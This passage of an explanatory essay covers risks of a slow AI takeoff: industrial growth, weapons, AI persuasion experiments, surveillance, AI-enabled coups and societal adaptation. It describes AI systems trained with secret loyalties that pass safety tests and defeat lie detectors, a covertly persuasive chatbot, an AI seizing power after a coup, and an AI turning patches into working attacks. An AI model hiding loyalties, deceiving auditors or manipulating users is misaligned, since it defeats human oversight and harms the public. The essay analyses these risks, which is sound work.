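Doubling every 2.5 years means growing 32% a year, which would easily meet Christiano's test for a slow takeoff if the whole economy grew that fast. But automated factories would start as a tiny part of the economy. If they made up 1% of industry and the rest didn't grow, they would need over 16 years to match it in size. They could grow faster at first if ordinary factories and outside investors helped to build them, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

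In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, physical output would double about once a year, even with 2017 production methods. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20 months. A later part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, allows for cheaper methods and arrives at a doubling time of four to eight months.

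Growth couldn't start at that speed, because today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and few machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Binder adds that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people.

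The tables make this estimate more credible than a guess, but they record purchases and leave out know-how. A new chip factory can have the right equipment and still take years to produce good chips. Binder's answer depends on AGI learning such work as well as experienced staff do, and on displaced workers being able to retrain and move. The yearly doubling is best read as how fast an economy could grow after it had solved those problems.

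### Does a robot pay for itself?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate how quickly robots could finance more robots. They assume a $100,000 robot replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. The robot works nearly around the clock, about five times the worker's hours, so its work is worth $250,000 a year. Running it costs $25,000 a year, so it pays for itself in a little over five months.

Humanoid robots have become cheaper. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized one for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

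The robots' limited ability is the weak point. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) finds that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. The table changes how much work the robot does and keeps MacAskill and Moorhouse's other figures.

| Work done, compared with their assumption | Payback at $100,000 | Payback at $20,000 |
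|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 months | 5 weeks |
| 50% | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| 25% | 32 months | 6 months |
| 10% | never | never |

At 10%, the robot earns only enough to cover its running costs, so even a free one would make no profit. Cheaper robots would probably cost less to run, but a machine that needs a person standing by would cost more. Wages would fall as robots took over a job, so later buyers would take longer to recover what they paid.

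Even a very profitable robot takes time to manufacture. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

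Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027, production could plausibly reach five to ten million a year by the end of 2030. Ten million robots, each working five times a person's hours, could do the work of 50 million people, or less than 2% of the world's workforce. The forecast does not account for robots helping to build more robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

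A partial version of self-expanding industry could appear fairly early, with AI planning the work and people doing much of it. An industry that needs almost no human labour would more likely come late in a slow takeoff, after AI can do most cognitive work and factories have had several years to produce capable robots.

### Copper, permits and heat

Material shortages would slow this growth less than people might expect. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar farms large enough to raise the world's energy use a hundredfold would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times as much as all known and estimated deposits contain. They note that the Earth's crust holds far more. But copper makes up only about 0.006% of the crust, so getting the missing 13 billion tonnes from average rock would mean digging up over 200 trillion tonnes, about 2,000 times the weight of all the materials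 the world extracts in a year. It would be more realistic to replace copper with aluminium, which is far more common and also conducts electricity well.

Binder adds that mining is only about 1% of economic output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. At today's costs, an economy without fossil fuels would double in size closer to every two years than every year. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

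Permit requirements could hold back growth in any single country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would only move the growth elsewhere, because a country that waived its rules would soon have most of the world's industry. Binder makes the same argument about American states. The argument is persuasive for the long run, but in the early years a permissive country would still have to import advanced chips and machine tools, which only a few countries make. Those countries could slow the whole expansion if they agreed to.

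The final limit is heat, because nearly all the energy that people use ends up as warmth. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider fusion plants that produce half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth, and estimate that the planet would warm by around 25°C. A planet settles at the temperature where it radiates as much energy as it receives:

temperature = ((absorbed sunlight + waste heat) ÷ σ)^(1/4)

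Here σ is a physical constant and the temperature is in kelvins. Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, which gives 255 kelvins. The surface is warmer because of greenhouse gases. Waste heat equal to half the absorbed sunlight would multiply the temperature by 1.5^(1/4), or 1.107, and add 27°C, which is close to their figure. If "half" means half of all incoming sunlight, including what Earth reflects, as their wording implies, the warming would be about 37°C.

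People now use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so this scenario is about 12 doublings away. That would take 30 years at one doubling every 2.5 years, or 12 years at one doubling a year. A hundredfold increase in energy use would warm Earth by about 0.9°C. Solar panels would cause much less warming than fusion, because Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight they capture anyway. Waste heat is therefore unlikely to stop an industrial explosion during the takeoff, though it could make a long explosion disastrous.

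### Larger arsenals

A larger industrial base can make more weapons. The explosive power of the world's weapons grew about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, mainly because of nuclear weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an industrial explosion could multiply arsenals again without any new invention. If today's stockpile of roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads grew in line with their example, it would reach almost 200,000 after ten years. They think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with current arsenals but much more likely with arsenals orders of magnitude larger.

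Governments don't have to let arsenals grow with industry. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than 80% since the mid-1980s, while the world economy has become much larger. Once a country can reliably retaliate, extra warheads bring little benefit. Drones, shells and missile interceptors are different because an army can use up huge numbers of them, so cheap production could quickly change who wins a conventional war. Large stocks of interceptors could also weaken nuclear deterrence.

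Small differences in timing or policy could become large military advantages. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, it means 1.75 times. If two countries started with equal industry and one put 75% of its factories into expansion while the other put in 50%, the first would have more than twice as much industry after ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that this favours authoritarian governments, which can hold down consumption more easily and ignore environmental rules.

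Kokotajlo's correction about technological leads applies less to industry. Rivals can catch up on ideas by reading papers or stealing secrets, but they can't copy factories that way. The leader's advantage could even grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which output follows e^(t²), so the growth rate keeps rising, and one country is always a year ahead of the other. The leader's economy is 20 times as large as its rival's at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2. With steady exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same.

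### Claims in space

Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, and asteroids and other planets hold far more material than people can reach on Earth, so industry in space could eventually grow far larger than industry on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare expanding into space to Russia's growth from a regional power in the 1500s into a vast empire. Russia still benefits from the land it gained, long after it lost the military advantage that helped it expand.

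The first country to build a large industry in space could gain a similar advantage without attacking anyone. Its factories would already be out of Earth's gravity well, while rivals would still have to launch everything from the ground. It could also occupy the best sites and use their output to expand to others.

Its lead could become permanent if it went on to settle other stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's total output. This figure is the minimum energy needed, and it excludes the much harder task of building a probe that can slow down at its destination and start a new industry there. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think defenders would have the advantage in conflicts between star systems, because a cloud of dust could destroy anything arriving at such speeds. Whoever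 settled a system first might therefore keep it indefinitely. Nobody has tested any of this, and they know of no standard analysis of the question.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but doesn't clearly settle who owns the material a company extracts there. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own what they mine in space, and a few other countries have done the same. The 1979 Moon Agreement would treat such resources as the common heritage of humanity, but none of the leading space powers has ratified it.

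Large-scale industry in space will probably arrive late in a slow takeoff or after it, because it needs cheap launches and machines that can repair and reproduce themselves far from any supplier. The rules for it have to come earlier, while other countries can still interfere with launch sites or refuse to sell parts. They would have little power over an industry that no longer needed anything from Earth.

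## Persuasion, surveillance and automated power

Anyone who controlled a self-expanding industry would still need other people's cooperation to rule a country. Rulers have to win people over, they can't watch everybody, and they depend on soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. AI could weaken each of these limits, and a country could then lose its ability to govern itself without any violence.

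### Fourteen minutes with a chatbot

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI was more persuasive than skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

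The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuader in each expert group won £1,000, which gave the experts good reason to try hard.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
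| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

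The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited.

Those claims didn't have to be true to persuade people, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong.

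When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

### Eight weeks in the background

People in that experiment were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, but few people do so in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states, who used it normally for four weeks.

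For the next eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a modified chatbot that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot raised the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

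Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, although a more sensitive scale combining three questions showed a small shift.

On that scale, the open conversation was about ten times as effective as the covert instruction. A factor of two arises because the covert instruction got the argument to only about half of the participants. The remaining factor of five arises because it shifted the people it did reach by much less. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey, since the shift was larger among people whose chatbot had an opening to raise the subject in the day before the survey.

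The two studies' results are therefore compatible. AI is very persuasive when people give its arguments their full attention, but they rarely do. Velez and colleagues chose a topic that comes up easily in conversations about work and money, but after five weeks only a third of the participants had encountered the argument. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot, but 40% of participants still never encountered the argument.

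A 1-point shift could matter in a close election. If 40% of voters used the same chatbot and it changed the votes of 1% of them, 0.4% of all votes would switch sides. That would reverse the result only if the margin was below 0.8 points. Opinions about candidates are probably harder to change than opinions about basic income, which few politicians discuss.

A chatbot that pushed harder would risk losing users. Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues think this gives companies a commercial reason to limit manipulation, and note that outsiders could detect a biased chatbot by testing its answers. Both protections depend on an open society. A government that permitted only one chatbot, and built it into schools and public services, wouldn't lose users by making it more forceful.

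Persuading a few powerful people may be more dangerous than persuading millions of voters. A plotter could target a minister or a general directly, and an official who relies on an AI adviser spends hours with it every week. Neither experiment tested persuasion of officials, who know their subjects better than most survey participants do. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, but it was still more than five points.

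### When people stop listening

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns of the opposite danger, that people who know AI can argue for anything will stop responding to arguments. This could be reasonable. Suppose people can find a convincing argument for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. An undecided person who hears a convincing argument should then be 80% confident in the claim. If AI can produce convincing arguments for 99% of true claims and 95% of false ones, the same person should be only 51% confident.

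A society that stopped listening to clever arguments would also ignore sound ones. It might have dismissed the warning about mirror bacteria, for example, which rests largely on reasoning that nobody can safely test. In a slow takeoff, AI could also discover uncomfortable truths that call for a change of plan, and governments could easily dismiss them as more machine-made persuasion.

So far there is more evidence that people trust AI too much than that they trust it too little. Participants in Hackenburg's experiments could barely tell true claims from false ones, and studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. A country could have both problems if people believed whatever their own chatbot told them and dismissed what everybody else's said.

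MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI to improve public reasoning overall. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20% for at least two months. They also suggest that AI systems could earn trust by making forecasts that anyone can check later, since a good forecasting record is much harder to fake than a good argument.

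### Reading everything

Governments already collect far more information than they can use. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informants to watch 16 million people, and it still couldn't follow most conversations. If a state recorded one hour of talk a day from each of ten million people, it would need 1.25 million people working eight-hour days to listen to all of it.

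AI removes most of that labour. Ten million hours of speech is about 90 billion words. If analysing a million words cost 20 cents, analysing all of them would cost $18,000 a day, plus the cost of transcription.

A keyword search misses people who avoid the obvious words, but a language model can look for sarcasm, anger or an unstated plan. It can combine messages with payments, travel records and camera footage. It can also reread years of old recordings once somebody attracts attention, so people would have to worry about how a future government might interpret what they say today.

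There is some evidence that this kind of surveillance works. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites work by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Facial recognition mostly shows where people are. Systems that also judged what people believed would be more intrusive, and would help dictators identify subjects who pretend to support them out of fear.

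### Can AI tell who is lying?

Reliable lie detection would make disloyalty even harder to hide, but nobody has it yet. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 computer models for detecting lies from words alone. Their average accuracy was 74.4% when half of the statements were lies. Trained people who score statements by hand reach 70% or 71%, and untrained people do little better than guessing.

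Newer technology has barely improved lie detection. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods, probably because researchers mostly asked them for a verdict without training them for the task. Accuracy also fell by almost five points when researchers tested a model on a new set of statements. In some earlier studies, models that could spot lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about intentions, the kind a government looking for plotters would care about.

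The 74.4% figure could be too high or too low for real interrogations. Only about one in eight of the reports used statements that researchers could fully verify, and 42% concerned fake reviews. The literature search ended in March 2025, so it missed the strongest recent models. But *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) found that language models were right only 54.6% of the time, about as often as untrained people, even though some versions could consult psychological theories of lying.

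Even with a much better detector, a government would struggle to find a few plotters among many loyal people. The table assumes that the government tests a million officials, 100 of whom are plotting against it, and that the detector is equally accurate for plotters and loyal officials.

| Accuracy | Plotters caught | Loyal officials accused | Chance that an accused official is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
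| 75% | 75 | about 250,000 | 0.03% |
| 99% | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 99.99% | 100 | about 100 | 50% |

A court couldn't convict anyone on the results in the first two rows, but a dictator might be willing to dismiss 10,000 loyal officials to get rid of 99 plotters. An inaccurate detector could also frighten people into obedience if they believed it worked.

The same tools could protect a democracy. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest using better surveillance to catch terrorists trying to make a biological weapon, or a group planning a coup. An AI could in principle read many messages and alert a human only when it found strong evidence of one of a few serious crimes. This would expose much less private information than having officers read the messages.

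Somebody chooses what a surveillance system looks for, and the target could change from people planning to release a pathogen to people planning a strike. Samuel Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, calls this "mission creep" and treats it as one route to totalitarianism, even where the surveillance was necessary at first. Coup plotters also often run the security services. Surveillance would protect against them only if courts or legislators could use it to watch the government, and few governments would agree to that.

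### Why rulers need people

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but many of them were reluctant to use force. Legislators got inside and voted against martial law, which ended after about six hours.

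Even dictators depend on supporters who could abandon them. Suppose a coup needs the help of 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or warning somebody. The chance that all 100 cooperate is only 0.6%. If AI did the work of 90 of them, only the other 10 would have to cooperate, and the chance would rise to 60%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real plotters influence one another and people often join whichever side they expect to win.

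Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways:

- **Open loyalty:** a head of state or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone at an AI company trains a system to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. It passes its safety tests and acts only after the army or government has adopted it.
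- **Exclusive access:** a few people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons.

One person could plant a secret loyalty in an AI system long before anybody noticed, and an AI that helped to train its successors could pass the loyalty on to them. The conspirator wouldn't have to recruit any officers, and the generals who bought the system might believe that they controlled it.

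### Three routes to a coup

The most direct route is a military coup. A leader could order automated forces to seize the capital, a developer could use a loyalty secretly built into those forces, or hackers could take over the system that controls them. The plotters wouldn't need the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. This kind of coup could therefore become possible well before armies are fully automated.

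A company or official could also build a new armed force. This would have been hopeless in the past, because recruiting and arming thousands of soldiers is hard to hide. But a company with automated factories could secretly make robots or swarms of drones. This would probably happen later in a slow takeoff, once robots had improved.

An elected leader might be able to use AI to seize power without force. During an economic or military emergency, a president could use it to draft decrees, find loopholes, pressure opponents and run the ministries after officials resigned in protest. Each step might look legal or temporary. Resignations and strikes are among the main ways to resist such a leader, but they become less effective if AI can do the work of the people who walked out. A government that drew most of its revenue from automated industry would also depend less on taxpayers.

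### What could prevent one

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the order, including the company's chief executive. They also want independent auditors to check these systems for secret loyalties, and developers to share their strongest systems with several institutions so that no small group has sole access. They want governments to require military AI to obey the law and not merely the head of state, and to buy critical systems from several suppliers.

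Buying military robots from several suppliers protects against a coup less than it seems to. Suppose an army buys from three companies, and each company's robots have an independent 5% chance of having a secret loyalty. The chance that all three groups do is about one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one does is 14%. If a third of the force is enough for a coup, the army has made a coup more likely than if it had used a single supplier. Using several suppliers reduces the danger only if the loyal robots would quickly resist the disloyal ones.

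Auditing is also difficult. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested detectors that look for signs of lying in an AI's internal activity or in the probabilities it gives to words. When researchers told models to lie, the typical balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. It dropped to between 0.50 and 0.65 for models trained to lie, as a secretly loyal system would be. Auditors can also inspect the training data and records, but the person who planted the loyalty might control those.

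Automated soldiers could also make coups less likely. Human troops sometimes obey illegal orders because they are afraid or confused, or because everyone else is obeying. If engineers could reliably train robots to refuse such orders, every copy would refuse. But the robots would need a rule for deciding who is right when a president and the courts disagree, and whoever wrote the rule would have enormous power. A government facing a real emergency might also insist on a way to override the rule.

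### How likely is any of this?

Armies tend to be cautious and will probably keep people in charge of weapons for some years. But acting faster is an advantage in war, so a country whose rival had stopped requiring human approval might feel forced to do the same. The war with Iran has already shown how little time people may have to check each target that software suggests.

Competition between AI companies offers better protection. If several have systems of similar ability, a plotter's AI would face others that could expose the plot or defend the institutions under attack. Such parity is more likely in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. The protection would weaken if governments merged the companies into one secret project, or if AI research sped up so much that a lead of a few months became decisive.

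Martin considers a permanent, expanding totalitarian state less plausible than a catastrophic war made worse by AI. He thinks governments are more likely to become somewhat more authoritarian, which would be neither permanent nor as bad as extinction. He describes these ratings as intuitive, so they are only weak evidence. Even a few decades without self-government in one large country would be a disaster.

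A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* suggests that a human coup would also make an AI takeover more likely. Plotters who replaced people with AI would have to trust it and would have few humans left to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could seize power for the plotters and then keep it. This might deter a sensible plotter, but people who attempt coups are often willing to take extreme risks.

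### Copying a regime

Lock-in means that a set of rulers or values becomes very hard to change. Dictatorships have never managed this for long, partly because dictators die and their successors want different things. If each change of leader had a 20% chance of ending a regime's policies, those policies would survive ten changes only 11% of the time.

AI supporters could remove much of that uncertainty. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that religions and constitutions last for centuries partly because people can copy their texts exactly. A regime could similarly save a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its AI soldiers, judges and censors with fresh copies, so that none had time to develop doubts.

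Storing the copies accurately would be easy. If a regime kept three and always trusted the two that matched, it could repair damage to any one of them. Getting the AI to apply old values to new situations would be harder. An AI that never learned would eventually face events its makers hadn't imagined, such as a new religion or a new kind of weapon, but if it did learn, its values might change, especially if they consisted of many habits and intuitions instead of a fixed list of goals.

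Loyal copies also don't protect a regime from foreign enemies. A country that froze its institutions might fall behind rivals that kept adapting, much as stagnant empires did. Lock-in would be most secure under a world government, because no competitor would remain. MacAskill and Moorhouse think explosive growth could lead to such a government, either because a single country became stronger than all the others combined or because rivals agreed to form one to manage the dangers.

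Rulers might eventually try to make people's values permanent too. Advances in neuroscience could let religious believers make themselves or their children unable to lose their faith. No such technology exists, and it is far more speculative than automated censorship. But parents already try hard to pass on their beliefs, so there would probably be demand for it.

### Promises nobody can break

Copied loyalty could also preserve an agreement. Countries often fail to make mutually beneficial deals because neither side can be sure that the other will keep its word. Two governments with automated armies could build a treaty into the AI that controls those armies, so that neither army would obey an order to break it. They could also have a separate AI, inspected by both sides, enforce the treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such systems "treaty bots".

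Binding promises could prevent some of the wars that new weapons might cause. A government that fears a rival will develop a decisive weapon has less reason to attack first if the rival can credibly promise not to attack it. Without a way to bind itself, the rival might break that promise as soon as it had the weapon.

AI negotiators could help two governments reach a deal. A government won't usually reveal the worst terms it would accept, because the other side would then offer nothing better. The AI negotiators could exchange this information privately, announce only the final agreement and delete everything else.

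Commitment technology requires each side to verify what the other's AI will do, and auditors face the same problem when they check an AI for secret loyalties. A country could show inspectors one system and install another, or hide a separate army that wasn't bound by the treaty. The technology is therefore unlikely to work early in a slow takeoff, when governments would need it most.

Commitments that worked could also be dangerous. A government could bind itself to retaliate against any use of weapons of mass destruction, even if its own people would suffer terribly as a result. This might deter an attack, but a false alarm would be catastrophic because nobody could call off the response. Two rivals could also bind themselves to incompatible demands, each expecting the other to give way. A treaty without an end date could remain in force after both sides had come to regret it. Expiry dates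 would avoid some of these problems, but a commitment that soon expires offers less reassurance.

### Who gets a vote

Self-government also depends on deciding who belongs to the public. Some future AI systems might have experiences and interests that matter morally. Researchers disagree about what makes even biological creatures conscious, so companies may create enormous numbers of digital minds without knowing whether those minds can suffer.

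The behaviour of AI systems won't establish whether they have feelings, because companies have commercial reasons to shape it. Companies that sell AI companions will want them to seem to have feelings, while those that sell AI workers may train them to deny having any, or to say that they enjoy serving people.

If digital minds have interests, excluding them from politics could be a serious injustice. But giving each running copy a vote would be unworkable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that this rule would give most power to whichever digital minds copied themselves fastest. In a country with 50 million voters, a company could outvote everyone else within a day by starting 51 million copies of one AI, and a ruler who controlled the copies could legally win every election.

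Giving each model one vote would stop AI systems from gaining votes by copying themselves, but copies with different experiences might no longer agree. Legislators could instead begin with protections that don't depend on the number of copies, such as a ban on torture or a right to be switched off on request. Rights to wages and property would be riskier, since AI systems could use them to gain influence. But these rights might also give an AI less reason to deceive people or seize power, because it could pursue its goals openly. Voting rights are the hardest of these to take back, because the new voters could block any attempt.

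## How societies might adapt

A legislature can spend years deciding who gets a vote, but a government may have only months to respond to a destabilising technology. The damage then depends largely on whether people are protected before attackers get the technology.

### Notice, design, deploy

Suppose the best AI systems become able to write software that guides a swarm of cheap drones to its targets without a radio link that defenders could jam. Such a swarm could destroy a city's electricity substations. At first only a few companies have an AI that can write such software, but 12 months later anyone can download one.

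Defenders take two months to notice the capability and three months to design a defence, such as nets and interceptor drones. They then need 18 months to install it at every substation. The whole response takes 23 months, so some substations are still unprotected 11 months after the capability becomes widely available. In general:

exposure = notice + design + deploy − time until the capability spreads

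If the result is negative, the defence is ready in time and there is no exposure.

AI could speed up the design work, but cutting it from three months to half a month would still leave 8.5 months of exposure. Most of the delay comes from deployment, which depends on budgets, factories, contractors and the companies that own the substations.

These figures describe the last substation to get protection. If installation proceeds at a steady rate and starts before the capability spreads, the average substation's exposure is the square of the last one's, divided by twice the deployment time.

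| Change to the example | Exposure of the last substation | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 3.4 months |
| AI cuts design to half a month | 8.5 months | 2.0 months |
| Deployment takes nine months instead of 18 | 2 months | 0.2 months |
| The capability spreads after 18 months instead of 12 | 5 months | 0.7 months |
| The capability spreads after 6.5 months instead of 12 | 16.5 months | 7.6 months |

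Faster design helps the average substation more than one would expect from looking only at the last one to be protected, but attackers can choose targets that are still unprotected. Defenders should therefore start with the most important sites. In the original example, they could protect 39% of the substations before the capability spread.

In the model, several technologies are also harder to handle than one when their defences depend on the same engineers. If three capabilities appeared together and the engineers had to install the defences one after another, the exposures would last 11, 29 and 47 months.

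### Where the time goes

Software security already faces the deployment problem. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair important software before similar models spread. By 22 May, the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Progress then depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

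Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, coped well. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits stronger models and better methods of directing them. Mozilla also controls its own code and can send updates straight to users.

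Many open-source projects depend on a few overworked maintainers. Resilient Cyber's *The Receipts Are In* reports that Glasswing disclosed 530 serious flaws to such maintainers in roughly a month, and that they had patched only 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Patches took two weeks on average, but that probably understates the usual delay because it excludes flaws that hadn't been fixed yet.

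Anthropic has not released enough detail for outsiders to check these results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) finds the low number of patches suspicious and rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. His doubts matter less for the response-time model, which doesn't depend on which AI found the flaws.

A patch can help attackers before it protects anyone. Firefox's code is public, for example, so a fix may be visible before users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which an AI called GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late, but this secrecy helps less if an AI can work out the flaw from the fix.

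### Half a year's warning

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before a capability spreads, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

The buffer exists because the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls. A government can follow the strongest systems by watching a few giant data centres, but to keep drone-swarm software away from terrorists, it has to control an ability that needs less computing power every year. Toner compares this to a world in which an atomic bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

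The best measurements of the buffer compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability. In May, it had estimated that the lag across all abilities had averaged four months since January. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own hacking tests to estimate a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

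Half a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of the buffer for hacking. The drone example assumed a buffer of a year. If it were 6.5 months instead, the exposure would rise from 11 months to 16.5.

The buffer may be longer than these comparisons suggest, because leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. The extra time helps only defenders who know about those models. Thieves could shorten the buffer by stealing a closed model. Nobody has measured the buffer for drone swarms or most other destabilising technologies. Attackers would still have to buy or build the drones, which should give defenders more time than they get with hacking tools.

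Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can wait before releasing open models, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. If defenders foresaw the drone software four months before it appeared, instead of noticing it two months after, exposure would fall from 11 months to 5. Delaying the software's spread by six months would have the same effect.

A buffer can also disappear without warning if a new technique makes models that people have already downloaded much more dangerous. Toner is pessimistic about a world that faces several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. A slow takeoff could easily create those conditions. She also doubts that adaptation would help much against an AI takeover, because people have no experience of living with machines more capable than themselves.

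### Avoid, defend, remedy

Defenders can use a buffer for more than physical protection. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most AI policy acts on the first two steps, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests, while adaptation acts on the use, the initial harm and the wider damage.

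"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" gives three examples: election manipulation, cyberattacks on infrastructure and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. The same method works for a drone swarm.

| Type of adaptation | What it does | Against the drone swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Makes harmful use harder or riskier | Sellers check who is buying thousands of motors, and police investigate suspicious orders |
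| Defend | Stops the use from causing the initial harm | Nets and interceptor drones protect the substations |
| Remedy | Limits the damage that follows | Hospitals run on backup power while crews install spare transformers |

Several imperfect measures can add up to good protection. If checks on buyers stopped half of all attacks, nets stopped 80% of the rest, and backup power prevented 70% of the remaining damage, only 3% of the original harm would be left. This assumes that the measures fail independently, but a clever attacker might defeat all three by buying parts slowly, cutting the nets and hitting the backup generators.

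Remedies are especially useful when nobody knows which technology is coming. A spare transformer helps after a drone attack, a cyberattack or a storm, while a net works only against some drones. But a remedy in one part of society can depend on other parts. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

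Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, puts it into practice and measures the results. They point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Adapting to AI may be harder, because its part in causing harm is often indirect and the technology changes while governments are still responding.

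### Measuring whether a country is ready

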